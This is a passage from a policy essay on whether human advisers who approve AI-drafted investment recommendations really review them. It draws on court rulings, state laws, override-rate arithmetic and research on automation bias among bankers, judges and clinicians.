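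In March 2025 the judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves, and every other claim brought by three of them. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The case resembles a dispute over Rosa's brochure because both depend on a company's own statement that a professional will make the judgement. By August 2026 the court had not ruled on whether a 1.2-second review counts as a review. Only two named plaintiffs remained, and the parties were asking for more time to gather evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

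Some states already have laws on who or what can refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, to make any such decision. Since September 2025, Texas has banned insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make these refusals, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, comes closest to defining an empty review, because it requires a medical director to look at each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

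These laws don't protect most Americans with insurance through work, because their employers insure them directly and ERISA prevents states from applying the laws to such plans. The laws also apply only to refusals, which makes sense in health insurance, where a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. An equivalent rule for investment advice would have to cover approvals, because approving the draft puts Rosa's money at risk.

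### Which tests fit investment advice

The requirements for authority and competence carry over to investment advice almost unchanged. For private credit, California's requirement that competence match the case is a better rule than requiring a general licence. Arizona's ban on relying solely on someone else's recommendation is close to what FINRA wrote in 2016 about representatives and their tools. Manatt's *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties* similarly quotes one of the law firm's partners as saying that advisers have always had "to do more than hand a client someone else's analysis".

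The Uber ruling offers advisers a lesson about evidence. Uber had a written procedure but lost because it could not prove that anyone had followed it in a meaningful way. In the United States, the regulator would usually bear the burden of proof, but a firm that advertises personal review already needs to be able to substantiate that claim. The test from the SCHUFA case is the least useful for judging an individual adviser.

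The consequences of a sham review also differ. In the EU, it makes the decision count as automated, so the company loses the benefit of having a reviewer and faces the law's restrictions on automated decisions. In the United States, where a firm may lawfully send out advice with no reviewer, a sham review mainly creates legal problems over the adviser's own duty and what the firm told its clients.

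### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

Some scholars think that requiring a human reviewer does more harm than good. A 2022 article by Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable by promising that somebody will catch the errors. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that their oversight works.

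The criticism fits Rosa's firm closely. The firm would find it hard to justify software that sold five-year lock-ups to retired people with no adviser involved. Once an adviser approves the drafts, the same software looks respectable, although he adds nothing. The Dutch rulings are another example. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm to fully automated decisions. A human who takes the final decision can therefore deprive people of that right, even if the algorithm was crucial to it.

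One reply to Green's criticism is that it applies to a formal human step, not to oversight in general. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who takes part in every decision from an overseer who watches the system and can step in. It argues that the second arrangement, done well, may protect people better than the first, where the human may do little more than rubber-stamp. This is a good argument for firms to put some of their reviewers' hours into monitoring the tool. It doesn't fully answer Green, because overseers can also trust a machine too much, and how often reviewers catch errors has to be measured.

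Rosa's case suggests a stronger reply, because neither testing the system nor monitoring it from above would have revealed her phone call. For some errors, the only available check is a person who knows the client, and dropping the requirement would remove that check. Green's demand for evidence still stands, and a firm could meet it by showing that its advisers catch such errors.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different objection in a 2019 article on what she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention fell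 on the pilots' mistakes, though years of automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at altitude.

An adviser who has 90 minutes to review 60 draft recommendations could be blamed for errors his firm helped cause. The firm chose the tool, designed the screen and set the size of the queue, but his name is on the log. A regulator may have little sympathy for him, since FINRA ruled against Cacace, a compliance officer who said he had no power to stop the brokers he monitored.

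The comparison with pilots has limits. The crew of Flight 447 had minutes to understand a failure they had hardly trained for, whereas Rosa's adviser is licensed, is paid for his judgement and could have spent ten minutes on her draft by spending less time on simpler ones. In practice, both duties apply to the firm as well as the individual. In the IBN case, FINRA fined the firm ten times as much as the supervisor, though it suspended only the supervisor.

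The five conditions help divide the blame between the firm and the adviser. The firm controls the time, the targets and what happens to a rejected draft, and it can keep complicated products away from advisers who don't understand them. If a condition under the firm's control is missing, most of the fault lies with the firm, and the SEC or FINRA should look first at the people who designed the queue. The adviser is responsible for learning the products he recommends and for using what his clients tell him. If he knows he has no time to review, he can also stop approving drafts, though Day's experience suggests the consequences he might face.

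## How often reviewers override, and what the rate shows

To check whether its advisers really review AI recommendations, a firm can start with the override rate in its approval log, which is the share of recommendations that a reviewer changes or rejects. An adviser who has never overridden a recommendation may well be approving them without real review, but a 6% override rate is very little evidence that an adviser is paying attention.

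### Two advisers with the same rate

The override rate depends on how often the tool is wrong and on how the reviewer treats wrong and sound drafts. Let e be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the catch rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects, and let f be the share of sound recommendations that he overrides by mistake. Out of all the drafts he sees, he rightly overrides e·d and wrongly overrides (1 − e)·f, so:

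override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose a careful adviser uses a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. He catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the sound recommendations, so his override rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 5.9%. A careless adviser uses a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. He catches 20% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the sound recommendations, so his override rate is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 5.6%.

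| Per 1,000 drafts | Careful adviser | Careless adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts from the tool | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts he overrides | 40 | 20 |
| Sound drafts he overrides | 19 | 36 |
| All overrides | 59 | 56 |
| Wrong drafts that reach clients | 10 | 80 |

The careless adviser gives bad advice to eight times as many clients as the other, but a manager who looked only at their override rates couldn't tell them apart.

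Comparing advisers who use the same tool doesn't solve the problem. With the 5% tool, an adviser who caught only 20% of the errors and overrode 5.2% of the sound drafts would also have a rate of 5.9%. An adviser who rejected six drafts in every 100 at random would have a 6% rate with any tool. Setting a minimum override rate would therefore produce overrides, but not necessarily more review.

The override rate is more useful once the firm has tested how often the tool is wrong. An adviser has to override a recommendation to correct it, so the share of errors he catches can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and he overrides 2%, he catches at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is right. A low rate can therefore be good evidence against a reviewer, but a high rate is poor evidence in his favour, because he may be overriding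 sound recommendations.

How much an override rate of zero proves depends on the number of drafts. Suppose again that the tool gets 5% of drafts wrong, that its errors fall at random, and that the reviewer never overrides a sound draft. Over 60 drafts, an adviser who catches 80% of errors still has about a 9% chance of overriding nothing, because the tool may have made few mistakes that day. For an adviser who catches 20%, the chance is about 55%. Over 300 drafts, the first adviser would practically never finish with zero overrides, and the second would do so about one time in 20. If Rosa's adviser approved all 60 drafts in his queue, that count alone wouldn't show much about how carefully he reviewed them. Several months without an override would be hard to explain, but if nobody knew whether the tool made mistakes, he could say that it made none.

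Banks met this problem years ago with credit ratings, where a statistical model proposes a rating for a borrower and a credit expert accepts it or replaces it and records why. Regulators require banks to track these overrides. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, argued that every model has a natural error rate, which depends on how well it separates borrowers who will default from those who won't. If experts override more often than that, either they are replacing good ratings with worse ones or the model is worse than the bank thought. If they override less often, they may be missing errors, or the model may be better than expected. Tasche worried more about high override rates, because they always point to a fault. Low rates are the concern when looking for rubber-stamping, and the only way to tell whether reviewers are missing errors or the tool is better than expected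 is to measure the tool's errors without relying on the reviewers.

An average override rate can also hide which recommendations an adviser reviews, just as averages can hide the difference between routine and contested proxy votes. An adviser could make all his changes to small rebalancing trades and approve every lock-up without reading it, so a firm should at least calculate the rate separately for recommendations that could seriously harm clients.

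### What bank staff do with a machine's advice

Nobody seems to have published an override rate for licensed US advisers who approve AI-drafted recommendations. Firms hold the logs and have little reason to release a number that a client's lawyer could use against them. Evidence is also scarce outside investment advice. Züger et al. (2025), who studied automated credit lending, write that the idea of a human in the loop hardly ever rests on evidence about the people who do the job.

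The closest substitute is a German experiment from September 2021, reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). In it, 27 experienced bankers at two branches of a large savings bank each assessed ten personal loans in which the bank's customers might invest, first alone and then with an AI model's estimate of the default risk. Of the 270 final recommendations, 30% differed from what the AI would have recommended. The bankers moved their risk ratings towards the AI's after seeing its estimate, but their ratings still differed from the AI's by almost one step on a seven-step scale.

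The bankers averaged about a minute per loan across ten loans, less than the 90 seconds Rosa's adviser averaged. They still had time to disagree, though each loan came with only seven facts.

The bankers' overrides also show that the override rate is a poor measure of quality. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Each recommendation was either to invest or not to invest, so every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Together, the override rate and the accuracy gap imply that 13 or 14 of every 30 changes corrected the AI and the rest introduced mistakes.

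An approval queue would probably produce far fewer overrides than 30%. The bankers had committed to a view before they saw the AI's estimate, and the researchers withheld its recommendation so that the bankers would think about the risk for themselves. The bankers could also earn ten euros for a correct answer. Rosa's adviser starts from a finished draft and earns nothing extra for finding fault with it.

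*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers at a small-business lender in China approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also lent more than it advised, at lower interest rates and for longer. The 61% isn't an override rate, because the lender kept no data on applications it refused, which were mostly cases where the officer and the AI agreed. The disagreement was still substantial, and the company had wanted it. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI turned down so many applicants that it held back the company's growth, so managers brought in people to make the final decision.

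Managers can therefore push the rate in either direction. A firm that pays a bonus for sending out 95% of drafts unchanged will see few overrides, and a lender that wants growth will see many refusals reversed. Neither rate is strong evidence of how well the staff judged individual cases, although the Chinese officers had some basis for judgment because they met each applicant for about 30 minutes.

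Overrides can also come from a rule that requires no judgment. In US mortgage lending, automated systems check whether an application meets the standards of the government-backed programmes. Lenders don't always follow the result, and Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) explain in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that many add stricter requirements of their own, called overlays. An employee who refuses a loan because of an overlay has overridden the software without forming a view of the applicant. An advisory firm that capped private credit at 10% of a retired client's wealth would generate overrides in the same way. Supervisors at Western International Securities applied a similar cap to the L Bonds without asking whether the bonds suited anyone.

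The best evidence that similar override rates can come from reviews of different quality is a field experiment with loan officers, which its author, Tian Lu, describes in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Some officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They didn't disagree with it much more often than officers who couldn't, but their disagreements were more often justified because they could notice when the algorithm's reasons didn't fit together. Officers who disagreed too much made worse decisions. In the formula, seeing the factors raised d and lowered f, so the override rate changed little.

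Yang and colleagues also studied how customers responded to the advice. They randomly told customers that it came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker alone, although the banker had used the AI in the last case too. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially on riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that this was because a person's involvement reassured them, not because they thought it improved the advice. Customers in this study gained from following the advice more closely. But Rosa would get the same reassurance from her adviser's name on a draft he hadn't read, which would make her less likely to catch the mistake herself.

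### Savers who choose for themselves

The most detailed recent experiment on following AI investment advice, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested savers, not advisers. The participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. They each divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI-generated portfolio and could change their allocation. The researchers randomly gave half of them an aggressive portfolio and half a conservative one, and added a short written rationale for half of each group.

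Of the 400 people, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average they went about halfway to it. Because people were randomly assigned an aggressive or a conservative recommendation, the two groups started from similar portfolios, so the gap between their final portfolios measures the effect of the advice. That gap was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations.

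These savers owed no duty to a client and had no queue to clear. They had also made their own choice before the advice appeared, as the German bankers had, and the recommendations came from models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The percentages therefore can't be applied to advisers. The finding that people often settle somewhere between accepting and rejecting a recommendation probably does apply to them, and an override rate measures that poorly. The log would record one changed draft whether Rosa's adviser cut her purchase from $200,000 to $120,000, which would leave her the $80,000 she needs next year, or only to $190,000, which would leave her $70,000 short.

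The experiment also shows that some people resist advice for bad reasons. The researchers found that 27% of participants believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way from their original portfolio to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about these beliefs after participants had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice. Either way, an adviser who overrides a draft because he is sure he knows better may be reviewing it no more carefully than one who approves everything.

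Other experiments with ordinary investors suggest that there is no single acceptance rate for algorithmic advice. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, though most chose the professional when they could pick their source of advice. An older online study, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), found that people initially adopted human and algorithmic advice at nearly the same rate, 56% and 57.7%. Acceptance of the algorithm rose over the first days, then fell back to roughly where it began after the model visibly failed. Advisers rarely get such a warning; a mistaken five-year lock-up, for example, may go unnoticed until the client asks for her money.

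### Judges, admissions staff and doctors

Judges have worked with machine recommendations for much longer. Many US judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, usually calculated with a simple statistical formula from age, charges and criminal record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the one randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time and made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see it. Other studies also found that judges override often. In Virginia, the recommendations' influence on sentencing shrank over the years, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming lazy.

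Advisers can take only limited comfort from that. A judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue about the defendant, and sees the score alongside the file. Rosa's adviser gets a finished recommendation with reasons in its favour, and nobody argues against it. Judges also have reason to doubt their tools. Given one randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend and one who doesn't, the pretrial tools give the reoffender the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People using a far more accurate tool would get less practice in disagreeing with it.

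Frequent overrides don't prove good judgement. Judges in Virginia departed from an algorithm's recommendations towards longer sentences for Black defendants. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some beat the algorithm by giving weight to facts such as a violent charge. Others did worse because they jailed people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. An adviser might likewise override a recommendation because of something the client said or because of a prejudice about similar clients.

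Agreement is also ambiguous, because a judge who follows a recommendation might have decided the same way without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested for this in a field experiment in selective college admissions. Two models scored every applicant, and the researchers randomly chose which score the reviewer saw. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, so the score often depended on which model was chosen. The reviewers' decisions barely changed with the score they saw, so they had evidently reached their own conclusions, however often they agreed with it. A firm with two tools could run the same experiment on its advisers. If their decisions followed whichever tool produced the draft, a high agreement rate would suggest that they were deferring to the tool.

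A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are thinking carefully. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts that prescribing software showed them about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Many of the alerts were trivial, so dismissing them was often reasonable. But doctors who see dozens of pointless warnings a day may also stop reading them, and then they override with as little thought as an adviser who approves every draft in the queue. Because overriding is quicker for the doctor and approving is quicker for the adviser, a very high or very low override rate may reflect only which choice takes less time.

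### Automation bias and how researchers measure it

An override rate can't measure automation bias, for the same reason that it can't measure the catch rate. Researchers measure the bias by giving people a task with a known right answer, letting some work alone and giving others wrong advice, then counting the extra mistakes in the second group. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Rosa's adviser made both, following a bad draft and overlooking a need it didn't mention.

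The method works well for investments when one option is plainly worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose online between two virtual index funds, one of which was always cheaper overall (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when the chatbot came from a bank with a disclosed interest in the outcome. Human advisers paid to promote a fund swayed people less.

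These participants were choosing for themselves, and professionals might do better, though not necessarily well. A 2012 review of clinical decision software by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The software was much cruder than current AI, so the figure is outdated, but the people who followed its advice included trained clinicians.

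These findings seem to contradict the research on judges. One plausible explanation is that the judges, admissions staff and German bankers had their own information or had formed a view before they saw the machine's, while the online investors, facing two unfamiliar funds and a confident chatbot, had neither. An adviser could be in the judges' position when the draft concerns a client he spoke to yesterday, and in the online investors' position when it concerns a fund he has never heard of.

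### What makes it better or worse

Workload is the influence on reviewers that has been studied longest. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of research on aviation, medicine and the military. The review traced automation bias to limits on attention and found that people were most likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot else to think about. Recent evidence from lending is consistent with this but suggests that the effect of tiredness may be modest. At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with what the AI's terms would have earned. Officers added less value at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner, but the difference was only around 4% to 5% of the usual variation between loans. The value they added was 10% to 20% lower on complicated applications,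 including those from industries the officer didn't know.

The lender's officers had half an hour with each applicant, so their fatigue is weak evidence about advisers who have 90 seconds per draft. Still, the comparison between fatigue and complexity suggests that a firm would do more good by moving private-credit drafts to advisers who understand them than by giving everyone longer breaks.

Experience gives reviewers only limited protection against automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. The results on unfamiliar industries suggest that familiarity with the kind of case matters more than years in the job. Long experience can also lead reviewers to override the model too readily. One of the Chinese officers told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model", and the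 researchers suspect that some officers change its recommendations partly to show that they are still needed.

Explanations have mixed effects. In Lu's experiment, they made loan officers' overrides better targeted. *1 + 1 > 2?*, a related study by Lu and Zhang at a large Asian microlender, found that evaluators did significantly better when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. In the Korean pension experiment, a short rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice. The results may differ because a loan officer with a thick file can see when a stated reason doesn't fit the applicant, while a saver has no way to check a paragraph about balancing growth and stability.

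Drafts written by language models are also harder to review, because the models tend to leave out caveats when someone asks for practical advice. Okumura tested four leading models from early 2026 on descriptions of statistical patterns that weren't strong enough to prove a cause. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers to academic questions, but in only 7% to 18% of their answers to requests for practical advice. Asking them to reconsider restored the caveat in most cases. The examples concerned companies adopting AI, not investments, but a recommendation in an approval queue is also practical advice, so an adviser can't take a lack of caveats to mean there was nothing to doubt.

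Reviewers can become less careful as a tool improves. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened résumés less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much and, in his phrase, fell asleep at the wheel. This means that e and d in the formula don't move independently. When a firm replaces a tool that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, its advisers' override rate should fall, but their catch rate may fall too. The firm's log would show only the lower override rate, which the firm would have good reason to welcome.

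Accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than others. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to count the default rate of each officer's past loans explicitly in their evaluation. Afterwards, what officers learned by talking to applicants added more value, and personal connections did less damage. But fatigue and complicated cases did more harm than before, perhaps because the officers now had more to weigh in the same time.

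Rosa's adviser is also responsible for his decisions, at least in law. But his firm can count his approvals every day, and nobody will know whether the private-credit fund was a mistake until next year, when Rosa asks for her $80,000.

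## Whether an adviser should defer to a tool that advises better

An adviser who approves every draft without review could argue that his duty is to serve the client's interest, and that good advice does this whether it comes from him or from the tool. He might add that the tool advises better on average than he does, and that when advisers like him change its drafts, they do more harm than good. On this view, an adviser who knows his limits should approve the drafts as they stand, and he may as well not read them, because reading would only tempt him to make changes.

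This defence doesn't depend on a heavy workload or a bonus for speed, and some of it has good evidence behind it.

### How good advisers are without the tool

Human advisers' record is not impressive. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes Canadian data in which advisers' characteristics, such as their preferred asset allocation, explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which move from shares to bonds as the investor ages.

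*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) found a similar habit among 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe. Advisers who held more shares tended to have clients who held more shares, though the link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers. Clients choosing advisers who think as they do may partly explain this. But client choice can't explain the results when the researchers gave the advisers ten fictional clients, and advisers with riskier portfolios of their own were still more likely to recommend the riskiest option. In a web experiment reported in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024), professionals took more account of the client's characteristics than lay people did, but also more account of their own income and dislike of risk.

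In 2018 a brokerage stopped showing its advisers which of a client's holdings were in profit and which were at a loss. Investors tend to sell winners too readily and hang on to losers. Andries, Bonelli and Sraer, in *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias*, found that this bias fell significantly afterwards among the clients who took the most advice, so the advisers had apparently been making it worse.

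### How good the tool's advice is

King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports the most direct comparison. The 190 advisers and nine language models each chose from seven portfolios, ranging from cautious to aggressive, for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. On the researchers' assumptions about market returns, £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £189,100 with the most cautious model and £230,700 with the average adviser. A typical fee of 1% a year would cut the adviser's figure to £190,300, and with a fee above 1.03%, the client would end up with more money by following even the most cautious model.

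The fee matters to a client deciding whether to hire an adviser, but it doesn't help the case of an adviser who charges it and then approves every recommendation the model produces. By the same method, a client who paid 1% a year for the most cautious model's choice would end up with about £155,700, less than she would get from either the adviser or the model alone.

The study is limited because its advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, its clients were wealthy and imaginary, and its wealth figures favor riskier recommendations, even though these don't suit every client. The models also varied widely. Some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers did, while one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall spread of recommendations.

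AI does well in other studies, which compare it with professional benchmarks or with people who have no adviser. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) asked 32 models to advise 64 investor profiles. The advice was generally suitable, and the portfolios' past performance was about as good as that of professionally managed benchmarks. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) had 1,000 Americans write their own requests for advice and simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's answers. Most would have ended up closer to what economists recommend, with more money in diversified share funds and savings of over $10,000 by age 30. The advice still relied on round numbers and simple rules, and told people to cut spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

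*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) found a similar result in real trading data from customers of a US wealth platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Customers who used the assistant moved money from individual shares into index funds, and the annual expected return they lost to poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points.

AI tools are weakest at tailoring advice to the client, which is the most important part of the best-interest duty. *One Size Fits None* tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 1,000 invented clients and found that it relied on a few simple rules. Giving it extra tools improved each portfolio's diversification but made the recommendations more alike across clients. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on 800 real household profiles, changing only the client's answer to a question about willingness to take risk.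 The models based the allocation to shares largely on that answer, although 41% of households in a national panel answered the question differently two years later.

The claim that the tool advises better is therefore believable for an ordinary client choosing among ordinary funds, especially if the alternative is an expensive adviser with strong investment preferences. These studies mostly concern the split between shares, bonds and funds, so they give little reason to defer to a tool that recommends an investment with a five-year lock-up. In the comparison of 190 advisers with nine models, the advisers and models also read the same description of each client, so the advisers had no extra knowledge of the client, which is the main advantage Rosa's adviser has over his tool.

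### Whether changing the draft makes it worse

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 1,955 results from experiments on people working with AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores usually vary. A difference of 0.5 counts as medium-sized. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone. In those, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

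That update follows *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments from before generative AI was common. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results, when the person was better than the AI, working together improved on the person alone by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. If the tool advises better than Rosa's adviser, the average experiment suggests that he should leave its drafts alone.

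But the results vary enormously between experiments, possibly because of differences in feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a response to the 2024 analysis, re-examined its 74 studies and found that most never told participants whether their decisions had turned out well. When participants got this feedback along with the AI's explanations, the combination tended to outperform both the human and the AI alone. When they got only explanations, it tended to do worse. This compares different studies, so it is only suggestive. Advisers rarely get prompt feedback on drafts that recommend lock-ups, which are among those that could do the most harm.

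Two field studies described earlier suggest that people improve on an AI's advice more by having information it lacks than by reasoning better than it does. The German bankers studied by Yang and colleagues had no information about the loans that the AI lacked, and they corrected its advice about as often as they made it worse, even though it had predicted defaults correctly on only 73% of test loans. The Chinese loan officers added value by using what they learned from talking to applicants.

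### When interfering costs more than it saves

Suppose the tool gives bad advice in 4% of cases. A restrained reviewer catches half of these errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the sound drafts, and 10% of his replacements are bad. A second reviewer also catches half of the errors but overrides 20% of the sound drafts, and 20% of his replacements are bad. These figures are invented, though a 20% override rate isn't absurd given that the bankers departed from their AI in 30% of cases.

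| Per 1,000 clients | Approves unread | Restrained reviewer | Free overrider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts that he lets through | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sound drafts that he overrides | 0 | 48 | 192 |
| All drafts that he replaces | 0 | 68 | 212 |
| Bad replacements | 0 | 6.8 | 42.4 |
| Clients badly advised | 40 | 26.8 | 62.4 |

Real review can reduce the share of badly advised clients from 4% to 2.7% if the adviser overrides the tool sparingly. An adviser who catches as many errors but overrides freely can raise the share to 6.2%, because he also replaces good recommendations with bad ones, so he would do less harm by approving everything unread.

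Keep e, d and f from the override-rate formula, and let r be the share of his replacements that are bad. Review helps clients only if the errors it removes outnumber those it adds:

e·d·(1 − r) > (1 − e)·f·r

Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors of the tool that gets 4% of its drafts wrong. If one in ten of the reviewer's replacements is bad, review beats unread approval as long as the reviewer overrides less than about 19% of the sound drafts. If one in five is bad, the limit is about 8%.

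Review has less room to help as tools improve. If the restrained reviewer keeps the same habits, he stops helping once the tool's error rate falls to about 1.1%. At 0.5%, he would raise the share of badly advised clients to nearly 0.8%. With a very accurate tool, rarely overriding sound drafts matters more than catching many errors. If the tool's error rate were 0.5%, an adviser who caught only a quarter of its errors could still help if he overrode just one sound draft in 200, because the share of badly advised clients would fall to about 0.44%.

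This is the best argument for deference, and firms should take it seriously when they train reviewers. Its one large gap is that it counts all bad advice equally. An adviser who worsens ten index-fund trades by choosing a slightly more expensive fund, and stops one retired client from locking up money she needs, looks bad in the table but has probably done his clients more good than harm.

### What the adviser knows and the tool doesn't

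The 4% error rate is an average over all the clients whose files the tool reads, so it doesn't apply to Rosa once someone knows about her phone call. When retired clients have just said they need two fifths of their money within a year, a draft that locks up all of it for five years will nearly always be wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that formulas generally predict behaviour better than clinicians do, described the same exception. A formula may predict that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

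Defenders of deference can reply that people often see broken legs that aren't there. The Korean savers who wrongly believed that their own portfolios beat the AI's on both risk and return made this kind of mistake, and an adviser who thinks that a client "seems nervous" may be nervous himself. A sensible rule would let the adviser change a draft only when he can name a fact the tool lacked or a false claim in the draft. He could then act on Rosa's $80,000 but not on a hunch about the stock market.

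The firm could also connect its call transcripts to the tool, which would have saved Rosa without any help from her adviser. That would narrow his advantage, perhaps by a lot, but some of it would probably remain, because clients don't tell their advisers everything in words. Brady Lochte, who runs a small advisory firm in Texas, writes in ImpactAlpha's *Fiduciary duty in the age of AI* that AI "can't read hesitation in someone's voice". In a comparison by Taylor (2026), *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, chatbots often gave sound guidance but frequently fell short on clients' personal circumstances. Lochte has a financial interest in human advice, as does the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners and publicised the comparison.

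The adviser may do more good before the tool writes the draft than after. Choukhmane and colleagues found that men received higher recommended share allocations than women, and that two thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote in their requests. The other third came from the model, which gave different advice when the researchers attached a different gender to the same request. A fuller, more structured description of the client's finances also improved the spending advice. An adviser who calls Rosa before the tool runs, asks what she will need next year and asks again how much risk she can tolerate improves the advice without overriding the tool. Deferring to the tool on index funds could make the whole service better if it frees up time for such calls.

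### One mistake in every file

A fault in a tool can harm the clients of every adviser who uses it, whereas a human adviser's bad habit hurts only his own clients. Baeckström and Matkovskyy warn that general-purpose models could push investors into herding. If many clients buy the same illiquid fund on the same advice, they may all want their money back at once.

For Rosa alone, a 4% chance of bad advice is the same whether the errors are scattered or shared. Shared errors are also easier to fix, because a firm can correct the software once, but no single change will correct 190 advisers who favour shares because they own them. On this point, the case for deference is stronger than its critics usually allow.

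The correction depends on somebody noticing the error, though. Suppose a firm's tool ignores planned withdrawals, which makes its advice wrong for 1,000 of the firm's 50,000 clients. If ten advisers each reject a draft and record why, the firm can search for the other 990 clients. If all its advisers approve drafts without reading them, the firm has to wait for complaints or hope that its tests cover planned withdrawals. An adviser who follows a tool because of its good record relies on other people to keep checking that record, and fewer people check it when many advisers approve drafts without reading them.

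### Somebody to punish

Andrew Lo of MIT objects that AI faces no consequences if it fails a client. Human advisers who breach their duty face regulatory penalties, civil liability and sometimes criminal charges. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, quotes him as saying that without such consequences, the principle of acting in the client's best interest "has no teeth". He told MIT Sloan that if ChatGPT gives bad advice or trades ahead of its user, "they will not go to prison".

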